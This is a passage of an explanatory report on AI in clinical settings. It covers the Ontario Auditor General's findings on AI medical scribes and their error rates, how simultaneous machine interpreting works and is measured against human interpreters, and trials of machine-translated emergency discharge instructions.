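| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
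| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still get 530 − 20 − 93 − 10 = 407 points, which is above the pass mark and slightly above the average approved vendor's score. A bidder with no presence in Ontario and full marks for everything else would get 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark.

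Supply Ontario rejects the criticism of the weights, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave enough weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. That is a fair point about the design, but the first stage relied on the vendors' own claims. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent security audit or certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment. Raza and Spithoff consider this reliance on self-reporting a more important finding than the hallucinations.

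Adding up points makes sense for criteria a buyer can trade against each other, such as price and training. It makes much less sense for safety, because a vendor's local head office doesn't help a patient whose record names the wrong drug. A minimum accuracy score would prevent vendors from offsetting poor accuracy with points for other criteria, although that score would still depend on two notes per vendor.

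### What two recordings can establish

If a vendor's product produces two error-free notes in two trials, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 78% on its failure rate, so the product could still fail in most consultations. Supporting a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 trials, all error-free.

A bad note is more informative, because it shows that the product can fail on a fairly ordinary conversation. It is little help in estimating how often the product fails, since one failure in two trials is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 99%. Pooling the vendors gives 40 notes, of which 23 missed mental-health details (eleven vendors missed them once and six twice). But all 40 come from the same two conversations. If the doctor in one recording mumbled the drug's name, that alone could explain all 12 notes that recorded the wrong drug. The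 test is therefore decent evidence that many products have these weaknesses, but a poor basis for estimating how often they affect consultations.

Because the recordings were processed offline, a vendor could also have run each one several times and submitted the best note. The Auditor General raises this as a risk but does not report that any vendor did it. If a product produced a bad note half the time, three attempts would include at least one good note 87.5% of the time. Such selection would have made the products look better, so the possibility is a reason to doubt the clean notes, not the errors.

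### Errors in use, and in newer products

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the products and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The audit did not examine notes from real appointments, but its test was meant to predict how the products would perform in them, and studies in clinics have found the same kinds of error.

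In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI note-taker in July and August 2024 and checked 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The physicians, who were volunteers, typically checked a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions of things they had forgotten. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians also reported fabricated diagnoses, examination findings and medication advice.

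Another reply to the audit is that the products have improved. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that hallucinations in "2024-era scribes" were not news (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). The Davis pilot also dates from 2024, so it can't show whether newer products are better. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial products in June and August 2026 on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which produced 565 notes. They used an AI model to search the notes for errors, then used two models from different companies to try to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

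The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the reviewing model, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how much better the 2026 products are than the ones Ontario tested, though the 2026 products clearly still make serious mistakes.

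If the products have changed too much for their old errors to count, as Falk argues, then the fact that they passed earlier tests is no longer a reason to approve them. A buyer may not know when a product has changed, since Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so it matters how AI notes compare with human ones. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a test of 11 AI tools and 18 human note-takers on five standard primary-care cases. The humans scored higher. In a back-pain case, they scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI tools scored 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. But five set cases cannot show how good a doctor's notes are at the end of a full clinic. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two raters using the original version of this scale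 barely agreed. They also cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

The most important reply is that a doctor checks every note. Crawford said practitioners will always do so before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), and Falk said every serious deployment assumes this check. OntarioMD issued guidelines on checking, but Ontario did not require the products to make doctors confirm that they had checked the note.

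Doctors catch some errors. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, said he had corrected a note that recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and another that recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker.

It is much less clear how many errors doctors miss. Taylor and colleagues obtained editing data for 960 notes. Doctors had changed a median of 9% of the words and had left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% among individual doctors. These figures do not measure how many errors doctors caught. In the checked sample, 68% of drafts raised no concern, so many of the untouched notes may have needed no correction, and many edits may have been matters of style. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings,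 or plant known errors in drafts and count how many remain in the signed notes. Taylor and colleagues did neither, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians auditing their own notes.

There are two reasons to expect doctors to miss a fair number of errors. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in four earlier studies that Fox and colleagues compare, and an omission is harder to notice than a wrong drug because nothing on the page prompts the doctor. Checking also takes time, and saving time is a large part of the note-takers' appeal. In one American study that Glauser cites, they saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of patient care. A doctor could easily use up that time by replaying even a few passages from each visit.

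The catch rate matters because the number of consultations is large. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that a national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, supports about 1.2 million consultations a month. If the Davis rate of 5.3% applied there, about 64,000 drafts a month would contain a potentially serious error. Catching 90% of them would leave about 6,400 in patients' records, and catching 99% would leave about 640. The Davis rate may well not apply to Canadian practices using newer products. Even with an exact count of draft errors, though, nobody could estimate the risk to patients without a catch rate.

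The dispute continues. In *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care* (December 4, 2026), Pettigrew and Longhurst urged patients to refuse the technology, partly because review by a clinician does not guarantee accuracy. But about 80% of clinicians in an evaluation of the national programme reported a significant reduction in cognitive load. This benefit might improve care in ways that a count of note errors would not show.

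### England's rules and their relaxation

The Auditor General cited England as a better model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), first issued on April 27, 2025, told health organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, document the risks and monitor the product in use. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), the guidance also said that products that summarise with generative AI would probably count as medical devices and need to be registered with the regulator, the MHRA. In June 2025, a letter made at least Class I status a requirement.

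Class I was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it is the lowest risk level and manufacturers certify themselves, as Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* explains. England had therefore also relied on self-declaration. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 note-takers offered to British clinicians in November 2025, only nine of which explicitly and publicly claimed Class I status.

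On July 29, 2026, eleven weeks after the Ontario audit, the MHRA dropped the requirement for ordinary note-takers. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but an identical product is one if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. The exemption relies on doctors' review of the notes, and nobody has properly measured how effective that review is.

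Under the current guidance, each organisation still has to produce a safety case, keep a hazard log and continually audit its notes, using data it collects independently of the manufacturer. Users must approve any output before acting on it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) adds that contracts should let buyers check performance when the underlying AI model is updated. These repeated checks are better than Ontario's single test because they can detect a product that gets worse. But the audits depend on local staff having the time and skill to do them, and suppliers on the national list again certify themselves, with NHS England checking only that their submissions are complete.

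### What Ontario has changed

Supply Ontario's clearest change is that all current contracts for note-takers now require an independent security report every year. For future purchases of AI systems, the agency has promised minimum scores and evidence of bias testing, and it will consider live demonstrations. It will also study whether requiring doctors to confirm that they have reviewed the notes is feasible. This would help with accountability, but it would only record that a doctor claimed to have read a note, not show that they read it carefully. In its responses, Supply Ontario does not commit to retesting the 20 approved products.

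The national programme has gone further on one point, because its advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. The Auditor General will follow up on Ontario's progress after two years and again after five. Before then, Supply Ontario is due to lead a much larger purchase, a province-wide medical records system for primary care.

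## Simultaneous interpreting by machine

Simultaneous interpreting means translating speech while the speaker is still talking. A doctor can correct an AI note before it enters the record, but someone listening to a live interpreter hears each phrase once and often has to respond straight away. Professional interpreters work from a booth, a few seconds behind the speaker, and phones now offer a machine version. In June 2026 Google added one to its Translate app for more than 70 languages. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, its translation also runs a few seconds behind.

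*Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) contrasts simultaneous interpreting with consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter or machine waits for the end of a sentence or turn before translating it. A simultaneous system has to commit to words before it has the whole sentence.

### Chained and direct designs

Most commercial systems have so far used a chain of recogniser, translator and synthetic voice, which lets developers improve or replace each part separately. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) chose this design in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, partly for its flexibility and partly because chained systems had done best in the previous year's contest.

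A chain of models is weak because each model has to rely on the output of the one before it. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, gives an example from a speech about "raw computing power". One product's recogniser transcribed this as "rule computing power", and its translator then produced a Chinese phrase about computing power that has rules. A human interpreter who was unsure of the word could have just said "computing power".

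A direct model translates speech without first producing a separate transcript. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Hikari, a modified version of Whisper. Whisper's encoder needs its whole 30-second window before the decoder can start. Hikari's encoder represents each moment using only earlier sound, and its decoder has an added WAIT token. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder produces either a piece of text or WAIT. The probability of WAIT should rise when the next word is uncertain, so the same calculation determines both what to write and when.

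Training such a model requires examples with the right timing, and recordings of professional interpreters are scarce. Koshkin and colleagues therefore had a language model translate ordinary transcripts and matched each translated word to its source word. They scheduled each translated word for release up to 200 milliseconds after its source word ended. The first version of the model tended to get stuck producing WAIT. They trained it further on examples where it had to catch up after an artificial delay, which reduced the average delay by 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the language, and improved the translations.

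Hikari produces text, so spoken output would still require speech synthesis. Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate takes in audio and produces speech that keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. A chain of separate models tends to lose these qualities when it converts speech to text.

### Waiting or guessing

The simplest rule for timing is wait-k, which Mingbo Ma and colleagues introduced in 2019. The system listens to k words, says one word of translation, and then says one more for each further word it hears. When the speaker stops, it finishes the translation.

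Consider a German speaker who says "Ich empfehle diese Behandlung nicht", which means "I do not recommend this treatment". The German word for "not" comes last. With k = 2, a system that picks the likeliest continuation would proceed like this:

| German word heard | English word spoken |
|---|---|
| Ich (I) | nothing yet |
| empfehle (recommend) | I |
| diese (this) | recommend |
| Behandlung (treatment) | this |
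| nicht (not) | treatment |

The listener has now heard "I recommend this treatment". "Recommend" was a reasonable guess, because most sentences that begin this way are recommendations. When "nicht" ("not") arrives, the system can add a correction but can't take back the word it has already spoken. A system that shows subtitles can overwrite them, but this helps only readers who are still looking at that line.

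The smallest k that works for this sentence is 4. The system then outputs "I" after "Behandlung", receives "nicht", and continues with "do not recommend this treatment". But no k is right for every sentence. German subordinate clauses can put the main verb after many other words. Koshkin and colleagues point out that a small k forces the system to invent that verb, while a large k delays every sentence intolerably, including the many that needed no waiting.

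A system sometimes has to wait even when it has received the crucial word early. For example, one English sentence begins "I met the man" and goes on to describe his red hat and blue suitcase. The verb comes second in English but last in Japanese, so the system has to hold "met" for several seconds while it translates the description. Newer systems therefore adapt the wait to the sentence, using either a separate component that controls when speech is output or, as in Hikari, the translation model itself.

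### Average lagging

Average lagging measures how far a translation runs behind the speaker. Let |x| be the number of words in the source sentence and |y| the number in the translation. Let g(t) be the number of source words the system has heard when it produces its t-th word. The formula is

AL = (1/τ) × Σ [g(t) − (t − 1)/r], summed from t = 1 to τ, where r = |y|/|x|

The term (t − 1)/r is the position of an ideal interpreter who keeps level with the speaker. The sum stops at τ, the first translated word the system produces after receiving the whole source sentence, because producing later words requires no more waiting for the speaker.

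In the wait-2 example, |x| is 5, |y| is 4 and r is 0.8. The values of g(t) are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the ideal positions are 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75. The differences are 2, 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25, so the average lag is 6.5/4, or about 1.6 words.

With k = 4, the translation is correct and has six words, so r is 1.2. The system outputs "I" after four source words and "do" after five, so τ is 2. The average lag is (4 + 4.17)/2, or about 4.1 words. An adaptive system could output "I" as soon as it receives "Ich" and then wait for the end of the sentence. Its average lag would be (1 + 4.17)/2, or about 2.6 words.

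| Strategy | Translation | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-2 | I recommend this treatment | 1.6 words |
| Adaptive | I do not recommend this treatment | 2.6 words |
| Wait-4 | I do not recommend this treatment | 4.1 words |

The wrong translation has the best score because the formula does not account for meaning. With both the adaptive system and wait-4, the listener learns that the speaker is against the treatment at the same moment, just after "nicht". The adaptive system looks much faster because it outputs "I" early, which is of little use to the listener.

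For speech, researchers usually measure lag in seconds, using several versions of the formula. One version, length-adaptive average lagging, stops a system from improving its score by producing too many words. Some versions count only the time spent waiting for the speaker, while "computation-aware" versions add the computer's processing time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) uses two other measures, the time from the end of each source word to the start of the matching translated word and the delay before the first translated sound, but gives no figures for either. Published delays are comparable only if the developers measured the same thing.

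### How good the systems of 2026 are

IWSLT, the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation, runs a contest in which research teams translate the same recordings. According to Koshkin and colleagues, the organisers' 2026 report found that teams had moved decisively to large language models and that all but one of the entries were chained systems. In the systems with large models, longer delays did not always improve quality proportionally.

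Koshkin and colleagues compare the published contest results with their own tests of commercial services. The table shows some of their English-to-German results. BLEU counts overlaps with a human translation, and COMET is a learned estimate of quality. Higher scores are better on both.

| System | Conference talks: BLEU | COMET | Delay | YouTube clips: BLEU | COMET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
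| NeMo (NVIDIA, chained) | 45.0 | 0.93 | 4.4 s | 29.6 | 0.79 | 6.1 s |
| MLLP-VRAIN (Valencia, chained) | 44.9 | 0.92 | 4.4 s | 27.3 | 0.63 | 4.5 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate (OpenAI) | 36.3 | 0.90 | 4.5 s | 36.1 | 0.87 | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (Google) | 26.1 | 0.84 | 2.9 s | 36.8 | 0.84 | 2.4 s |
| Hikari (direct) | 29.1 | 0.79 | 1.4 s | 34.1 | 0.83 | 2.0 s |

The two contest entries lead on conference talks but fall behind on YouTube clips, where MLLP-VRAIN's COMET score drops from 0.92 to 0.63. The commercial services' scores vary less between the two. The drop looks like distribution shift, perhaps because researchers have been able to develop their systems on similar talks since 2023. A buyer who saw only the results for talks would choose the wrong system for YouTube.

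The delays are less comparable than they look. The figures for the commercial services include up to about a second of network and server time. Koshkin and colleagues list every delay as StreamLAAL, a version of length-adaptive average lagging for long recordings, but Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues say the contest measures delay with a different formula, LongYAAL. A gap of half a second between a contest entry and a commercial service therefore means little. The difference between Hikari's 1.4 seconds and NeMo's 4.4 is probably real, although Hikari's shorter delay comes with a considerable loss of quality.

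Systems that speak their translations can be much slower. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 on conference talks and measured delays of 5.3 seconds into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. Meta's older SeamlessStreaming took 2.4 seconds into Japanese. ByteDance's system was seven seconds slower but scored only 2.6 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, with 45.5 against Meta's 42.9. At an ordinary speaking rate, a listener nine seconds behind is about twenty words behind the speaker, and will struggle to ask a question before the speaker has moved on.

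Developers' own comparisons are harder to use. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) describes a direct model that listeners rated about as highly as ByteDance's, but they heard only 15 samples in each direction and agreed with one another only moderately. *Babelfish* (2026), a November paper on English and Chinese, compares its model with four commercial services. OpenAI's service returned valid results for only part of one test set, and the delay figures leave out empty outputs. That is reasonable for measuring delay, but for a listener, no translation is worse than a late one.

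### Twenty-six interpreters and five machines

Ding, who teaches at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, published the most informative comparison of machine and human interpreting from English into Chinese on November 15, 2026. Fourteen professional interpreters, with ten years' experience on average, and twelve advanced students interpreted passages from a prepared address on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ding slowed both recordings by 10% and took two consecutive passages from each. Participants learned the topic only on arrival, and each had a live transcript on screen for either the address or the interview.

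In February 2026 she played the same recordings to five commercial products: Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. She and a second experienced interpreter divided each passage into about 25 key messages and marked the errors. A major error distorts, contradicts or omits a key message, and a minor error affects only precision. The score is the number of major errors plus one fifth the number of minor errors, so lower is better. The figures in brackets show how many of the 26 people each product beat.

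| Product | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

On the prepared speech, the best product beat most of the interpreters. On the interview, the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1, and no product came close. Scores for the quality of the Chinese followed a similar pattern, except that the machines did worse throughout. On the interview, no product scored higher than any interpreter on this measure.

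The totals don't show that the machine and the interpreters made different kinds of errors. On the second part of the speech, product B distorted four key messages, while the eight best interpreters distorted 1.2 on average. But B left out no minor details, while the interpreters left out about ten each, including items in lists. People under pressure drop less important points to protect the main one, whereas the machine keeps nearly everything but gets some of it wrong. Ding argues that a distortion may be the more dangerous error because it gives the listener false information with no sign that it is false. She did not test this on listeners, but it seems right for most purposes.

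Some of the translations badly distorted what was said. Amodei said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer answered "Not at all". Product B merged the two remarks, so that Amodei thanked the host for not having him attend in person. When Amodei said of AI's progress that "that march has just been constant", four of the five products translated "march" as the month. None of the human interpreters made either mistake.

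Better speech recognition would prevent only some of these errors. The raters traced four of product B's five major errors on the second part of the speech to misheard words or misplaced sentence breaks. On the first part of the interview, they traced only 18% of its major errors to recognition. The rest arose in translation, mostly because the product did not use the context.

The study has important limits. Each kind of speech comes from one recording, so the gap could reflect Amodei's faster delivery or the presence of two speakers as well as the lack of a script. Both men are native speakers of English with standard accents, which favours the machines. One of the two raters ran the study, although both scored the machine transcripts unnamed and mixed with human ones. Ding also scored only the final text on each product's screen, ignoring delay and any earlier rewriting. A product that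 displayed a wrong phrase and replaced it two seconds later would have received credit for the corrected version, whereas an interpreter who misspoke had to correct herself aloud.

### Earlier claims of parity

In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched human quality in translating written Chinese news into English, a task with no time pressure. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, recount the reply from Läubli and colleagues, who pointed out that the professional translations in Microsoft's experiment contained significantly fewer errors than the system's. Läubli and colleagues also argued that the result depended on how much context the judges saw and how the reference translations had been made.

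In 2024, ByteDance researchers made a similar claim for live speech translation between English and Chinese. Ding notes that they took their threshold for human performance from earlier literature, and that no interpreters worked on the same speeches. A fixed threshold can't account for how hard a particular speech is. In her own study, for example, the students averaged 11.8 errors on one half of the interview and 15.7 on the other.

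Her results on the prepared speech come closer to supporting a parity claim than either of these, because people and machines worked from the same recording. But the claim would apply only to one or two products out of five, on one speech, in one direction. Other recent comparisons favour people. A Polish-English study by Korybski and colleagues found that professionals outperformed final-year students, who outperformed the machines. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether translations convey the speaker's intent in addition to the words. The best system scored 1.2 points below people on a five-point scale.

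### What BLEU and COMET miss

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. One of these, BLEU, counts how many of a translation's single words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference.

Take "I do not recommend this treatment" as the reference. The wait-2 output, "I recommend this treatment", matches it on all four words and on two of its three word pairs. A correct alternative, "I advise against this treatment", matches on three of five words and one of four pairs. A simplified BLEU that uses only words and pairs would be

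- wrong translation: √(4/4 × 2/3) × e^(1 − 6/4) = 0.50
- correct translation: √(3/5 × 1/4) × e^(1 − 6/5) = 0.32

The translation with the opposite meaning scores much higher because BLEU treats "not" like any other word. Full BLEU uses longer runs of words and pools the counts across whole texts, but it works on the same principle.

COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, can match "advise against" with "do not recommend", and it is usually the better metric. But it gives each sentence a single score for overall quality, so a sentence with one reversed word can still score well because the rest is on topic, fluent and complete. Developers then average the scores over a test set, where a single reversal among hundreds of sentences barely changes the average.

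Both scores can penalise good interpreting. If a speaker gives the same warning twice, an interpreter may give it once, more briefly, and use the time to catch up. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which professional interpreters preferred a condensed version but COMET gave a higher score to a wordier one. This could hold back researchers who want machines to condense too. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (Zhang, Yang and Nakamura, 2026) adapts interpreters' strategies of this kind for language models, but tuning a system for a higher BLEU score would train it not to use them.

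Downie and Moorkens raise a more fundamental objection, that these scores measure only how closely an output matches the source or a reference and do not account for who is listening or why. Developers created the scores to check quickly whether a change had improved a system. Delegates at one philosophy conference all told a researcher that fidelity to the speaker's meaning mattered most, but no two agreed on what that fidelity involved. Downie and Moorkens also give little weight to findings that automatic scores agree well with human ones. Agreement tends to be higher when the human raters follow a rigid scheme, and they take this to mean that the people have started rating like machines.

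No single number can certify an interpreting system for every setting. But some mistranslations, such as "I recommend this treatment", are errors in any setting. An automatic check that reliably caught them would be very useful, even without information about the audience.

EviSI, which Yan and colleagues developed at Huawei, is an attempt at one. A language model lists the key facts and events in the source speech, then checks whether each translation conveys them, accepting paraphrase and condensation. It also looks for errors of logic and fluency. Ordinary code then deducts points from 100. The deduction for an event is 5 × importance (from 1 to 3) × loss, where the loss is 0 for an equivalent meaning, 0.8 for a missing event and 1 for a contradicted one. A translation that reversed a recommendation of the highest importance would therefore lose 15 points, while one that said "I advise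 against this treatment" would lose none. A translation that omitted the recommendation would lose 12, which seems too close to 15 if Ding is right that distortions are more dangerous than omissions.

Yan and colleagues tested EviSI on six commercial systems that professional interpreters had already rated. For English into Chinese, EviSI ordered all 15 pairs of systems as the interpreters had. COMET's agreement corresponds to nine pairs, little better than chance, and BLEU did better, with 12. For Chinese into English, EviSI agreed with the interpreters on 11 pairs, about the same as BLEU.

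EviSI was not clearly better than COMET at scoring individual outputs. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.44 into Chinese and 0.43 into English, compared with 0.38 and 0.44 for the best version of COMET, and chance could explain the differences. There was also no separate test set, so EviSI's perfect ordering of the systems may partly reflect choices made while looking at the same data. EviSI looks promising for comparing systems, but listeners can't yet rely on it to judge whether a particular passage is right.

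### Signalling doubt

A human interpreter who mishears a figure can say "about three hundred", leave it out, or ask the speaker to repeat it. Fantinuoli argues that current systems can do none of this. When the input is unclear, they usually produce the most probable translation, as fluently as everything else. He considers this a safety problem in medical and legal settings, because listeners cannot tell which sentences to question.

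He sketches a remedy in which the system monitors its own confidence. If the recogniser's confidence falls below 0.75, or the estimated quality of the translation falls below 0.6, the system would paraphrase cautiously, add a word such as "approximately", or drop the doubtful phrase. He offers these thresholds as an illustration and has not tested them.

The main difficulty is that systems are often confident when they are wrong. Whisper, for example, is often confident when it transcribes silence as words. The recognisers in Ding's study transcribed "march" correctly, so a check on their confidence would not have flagged a problem. Only 18% of product B's major errors in the interview passage came from recognition, so such a check would probably have missed most of them. An estimate of translation quality might catch more, but COMET correlates only weakly with human judgements of individual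 outputs.

Some of the pieces needed to warn listeners about doubtful translations already exist. Hikari's WAIT probability is a kind of doubt signal, but the system uses it only to delay its output and doesn't show it to the listener. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a voice assistant model, GPT-Realtime-2, that can say "I'm having trouble with that right now", but doesn't attribute this ability to GPT-Realtime-Translate, which OpenAI released on the same day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the August update of its model card, warns that the translator can struggle with non-native accents and rapid changes of language, but mentions no way for it to tell listeners when it does.

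All five products that Ding tested display a transcript of the original speech beside the translation. A listener who reads some English could have spotted "rule computing power" in the transcript, but the people who depend most on the translation are the least able to make this check.

Asking the speaker to repeat something suits a conversation better than a lecture, where one listener's machine can hardly interrupt. It also takes time, and people would soon switch off a system that asked too often. Fantinuoli accepts that different settings need different abilities, and that a system with only some of them might still be good enough.

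### Where there is no interpreter

Nobody would have hired an interpreter for most conversations between people who share no language. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, is testing Google's model on calls between drivers and travellers who are trying to find each other. Its users make more than 10 million voice calls a month. OpenAI's translator costs $0.034 a minute, or about $2 an hour. It accepts input in more than 70 languages but produces speech in only 13. One good system can also serve many conversations at once, at any hour, without the fatigue that affects human interpreters.

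Even a mediocre translation on such a call is likely to be better than gestures, a few shared words or giving up. Mistakes also do little harm and are easy to notice. If the driver goes to the wrong gate, for example, one of them calls again.

The case for machine interpreting is nearly as good for a prepared lecture that would otherwise go untranslated, provided the listener has one of the better products. In Ding's study, two of the five products did worse than every interpreter, including the students, on every passage. She labelled the products A to E at random and does not reveal which is which, so listeners cannot use her results to avoid those two.

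The case for machine interpreting is weaker when a mistake could do serious harm and neither side would notice it. A patient who is given the mistranslation "I recommend this treatment" has no reason to ask the doctor to repeat it. People who know they have not understood usually look for help, but a fluent wrong translation may keep them from realising they need it, so the machine can be worse than no interpreter.

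## Machine translation between clinicians and patients

Hospitals use machine translation in two main ways. During a consultation, an app can translate speech between a clinician and a patient who share no language. When a patient leaves the emergency department, software can translate the written discharge instructions, which give the diagnosis, the drugs to take and the warning signs that mean the patient should return. A bilingual person can check a written translation before the patient gets it, but checking live speech would hold up the conversation.

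About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and about half of the adults among them report a language barrier in health care. Many clinicians already use whatever translation tool is available. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 physicians for *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, and nearly a third said they used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

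### "Take with food"

*Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations. One of the researchers, Yanjun Gao, gives the example of "take with food" translated as "do not take with food". This translation can still get an acceptable score when the scoring method counts shared words.

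The mistake would matter a great deal for some drugs, such as rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots. At its higher doses, the body absorbs about a third less of it on an empty stomach. A patient who followed the wrong instruction, which looks normal, would be underdosed every day.

### Trials of written instructions

Two abstracts from the May 2026 meeting of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine report encouraging results. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters. Each translated 53 instructions written by clinicians, spelling mistakes included, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, for a total of 477 translations. Interpreters scored each translation from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it, and they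 often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

Both machines were "non-inferior" to the professionals in all three languages on adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors. This means the analysis could rule out an average score more than 0.5 points below the professionals'. Half a point is a wide margin for a safety question, because the average would drop by that much if one translation in eight fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same.

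The abstract also reports no significant difference in how often clinically significant errors occurred, but it does not give the rates. With 53 translations per method in each language, even a difference of one error versus five would not be significant on a standard test. The study is good evidence that typical machine translations are close to professional quality, but much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous mistranslations.

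The second abstract, *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), followed 65 emergency patients who preferred Spanish. The first 22 received the usual instructions, and the other 43 also received a translation by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. A Spanish-speaking physician reviewed every translation within 24 hours and flagged a clinically significant error in one, where the model had translated "driving" as "conducción", which can also mean the conduction of heat or electricity.

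One error in 43 is 2.3%, but the true rate could be very different. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the error rate p at which one error or none in 43 translations would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)⁴³ + 43p(1 − p)⁴² = 0.025

This gives p = 12.3% for the upper end, and the matching calculation for the lower end gives 0.06%. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from about one dangerous translation in 1,700 to one in eight. It also depends on the single reviewer having missed nothing.

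The same study tested whether the translations helped. Interviewers reached 43 of the 65 patients within eight days and scored their understanding of seven topics on a four-point scale. Most scores were high with or without a translation. Patients understood least about when to return to hospital, where the median score was 1 without a translation and 2 with one. This benefit is uncertain because the groups were not randomised and a third of the patients were not interviewed.

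*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on translating emergency discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but were less accurate in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less.

Error rates per sentence look much lower than error rates per document. In a 2019 study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence instruction would contain at least one potentially harmful error 18% of the time in Spanish and 57% of the time in Chinese. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would lower both figures. Even so, one flagged document in 43 suggests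 real progress in Spanish since 2019, and the models in these trials are already at least a generation out of date.

### Spanish and less common languages

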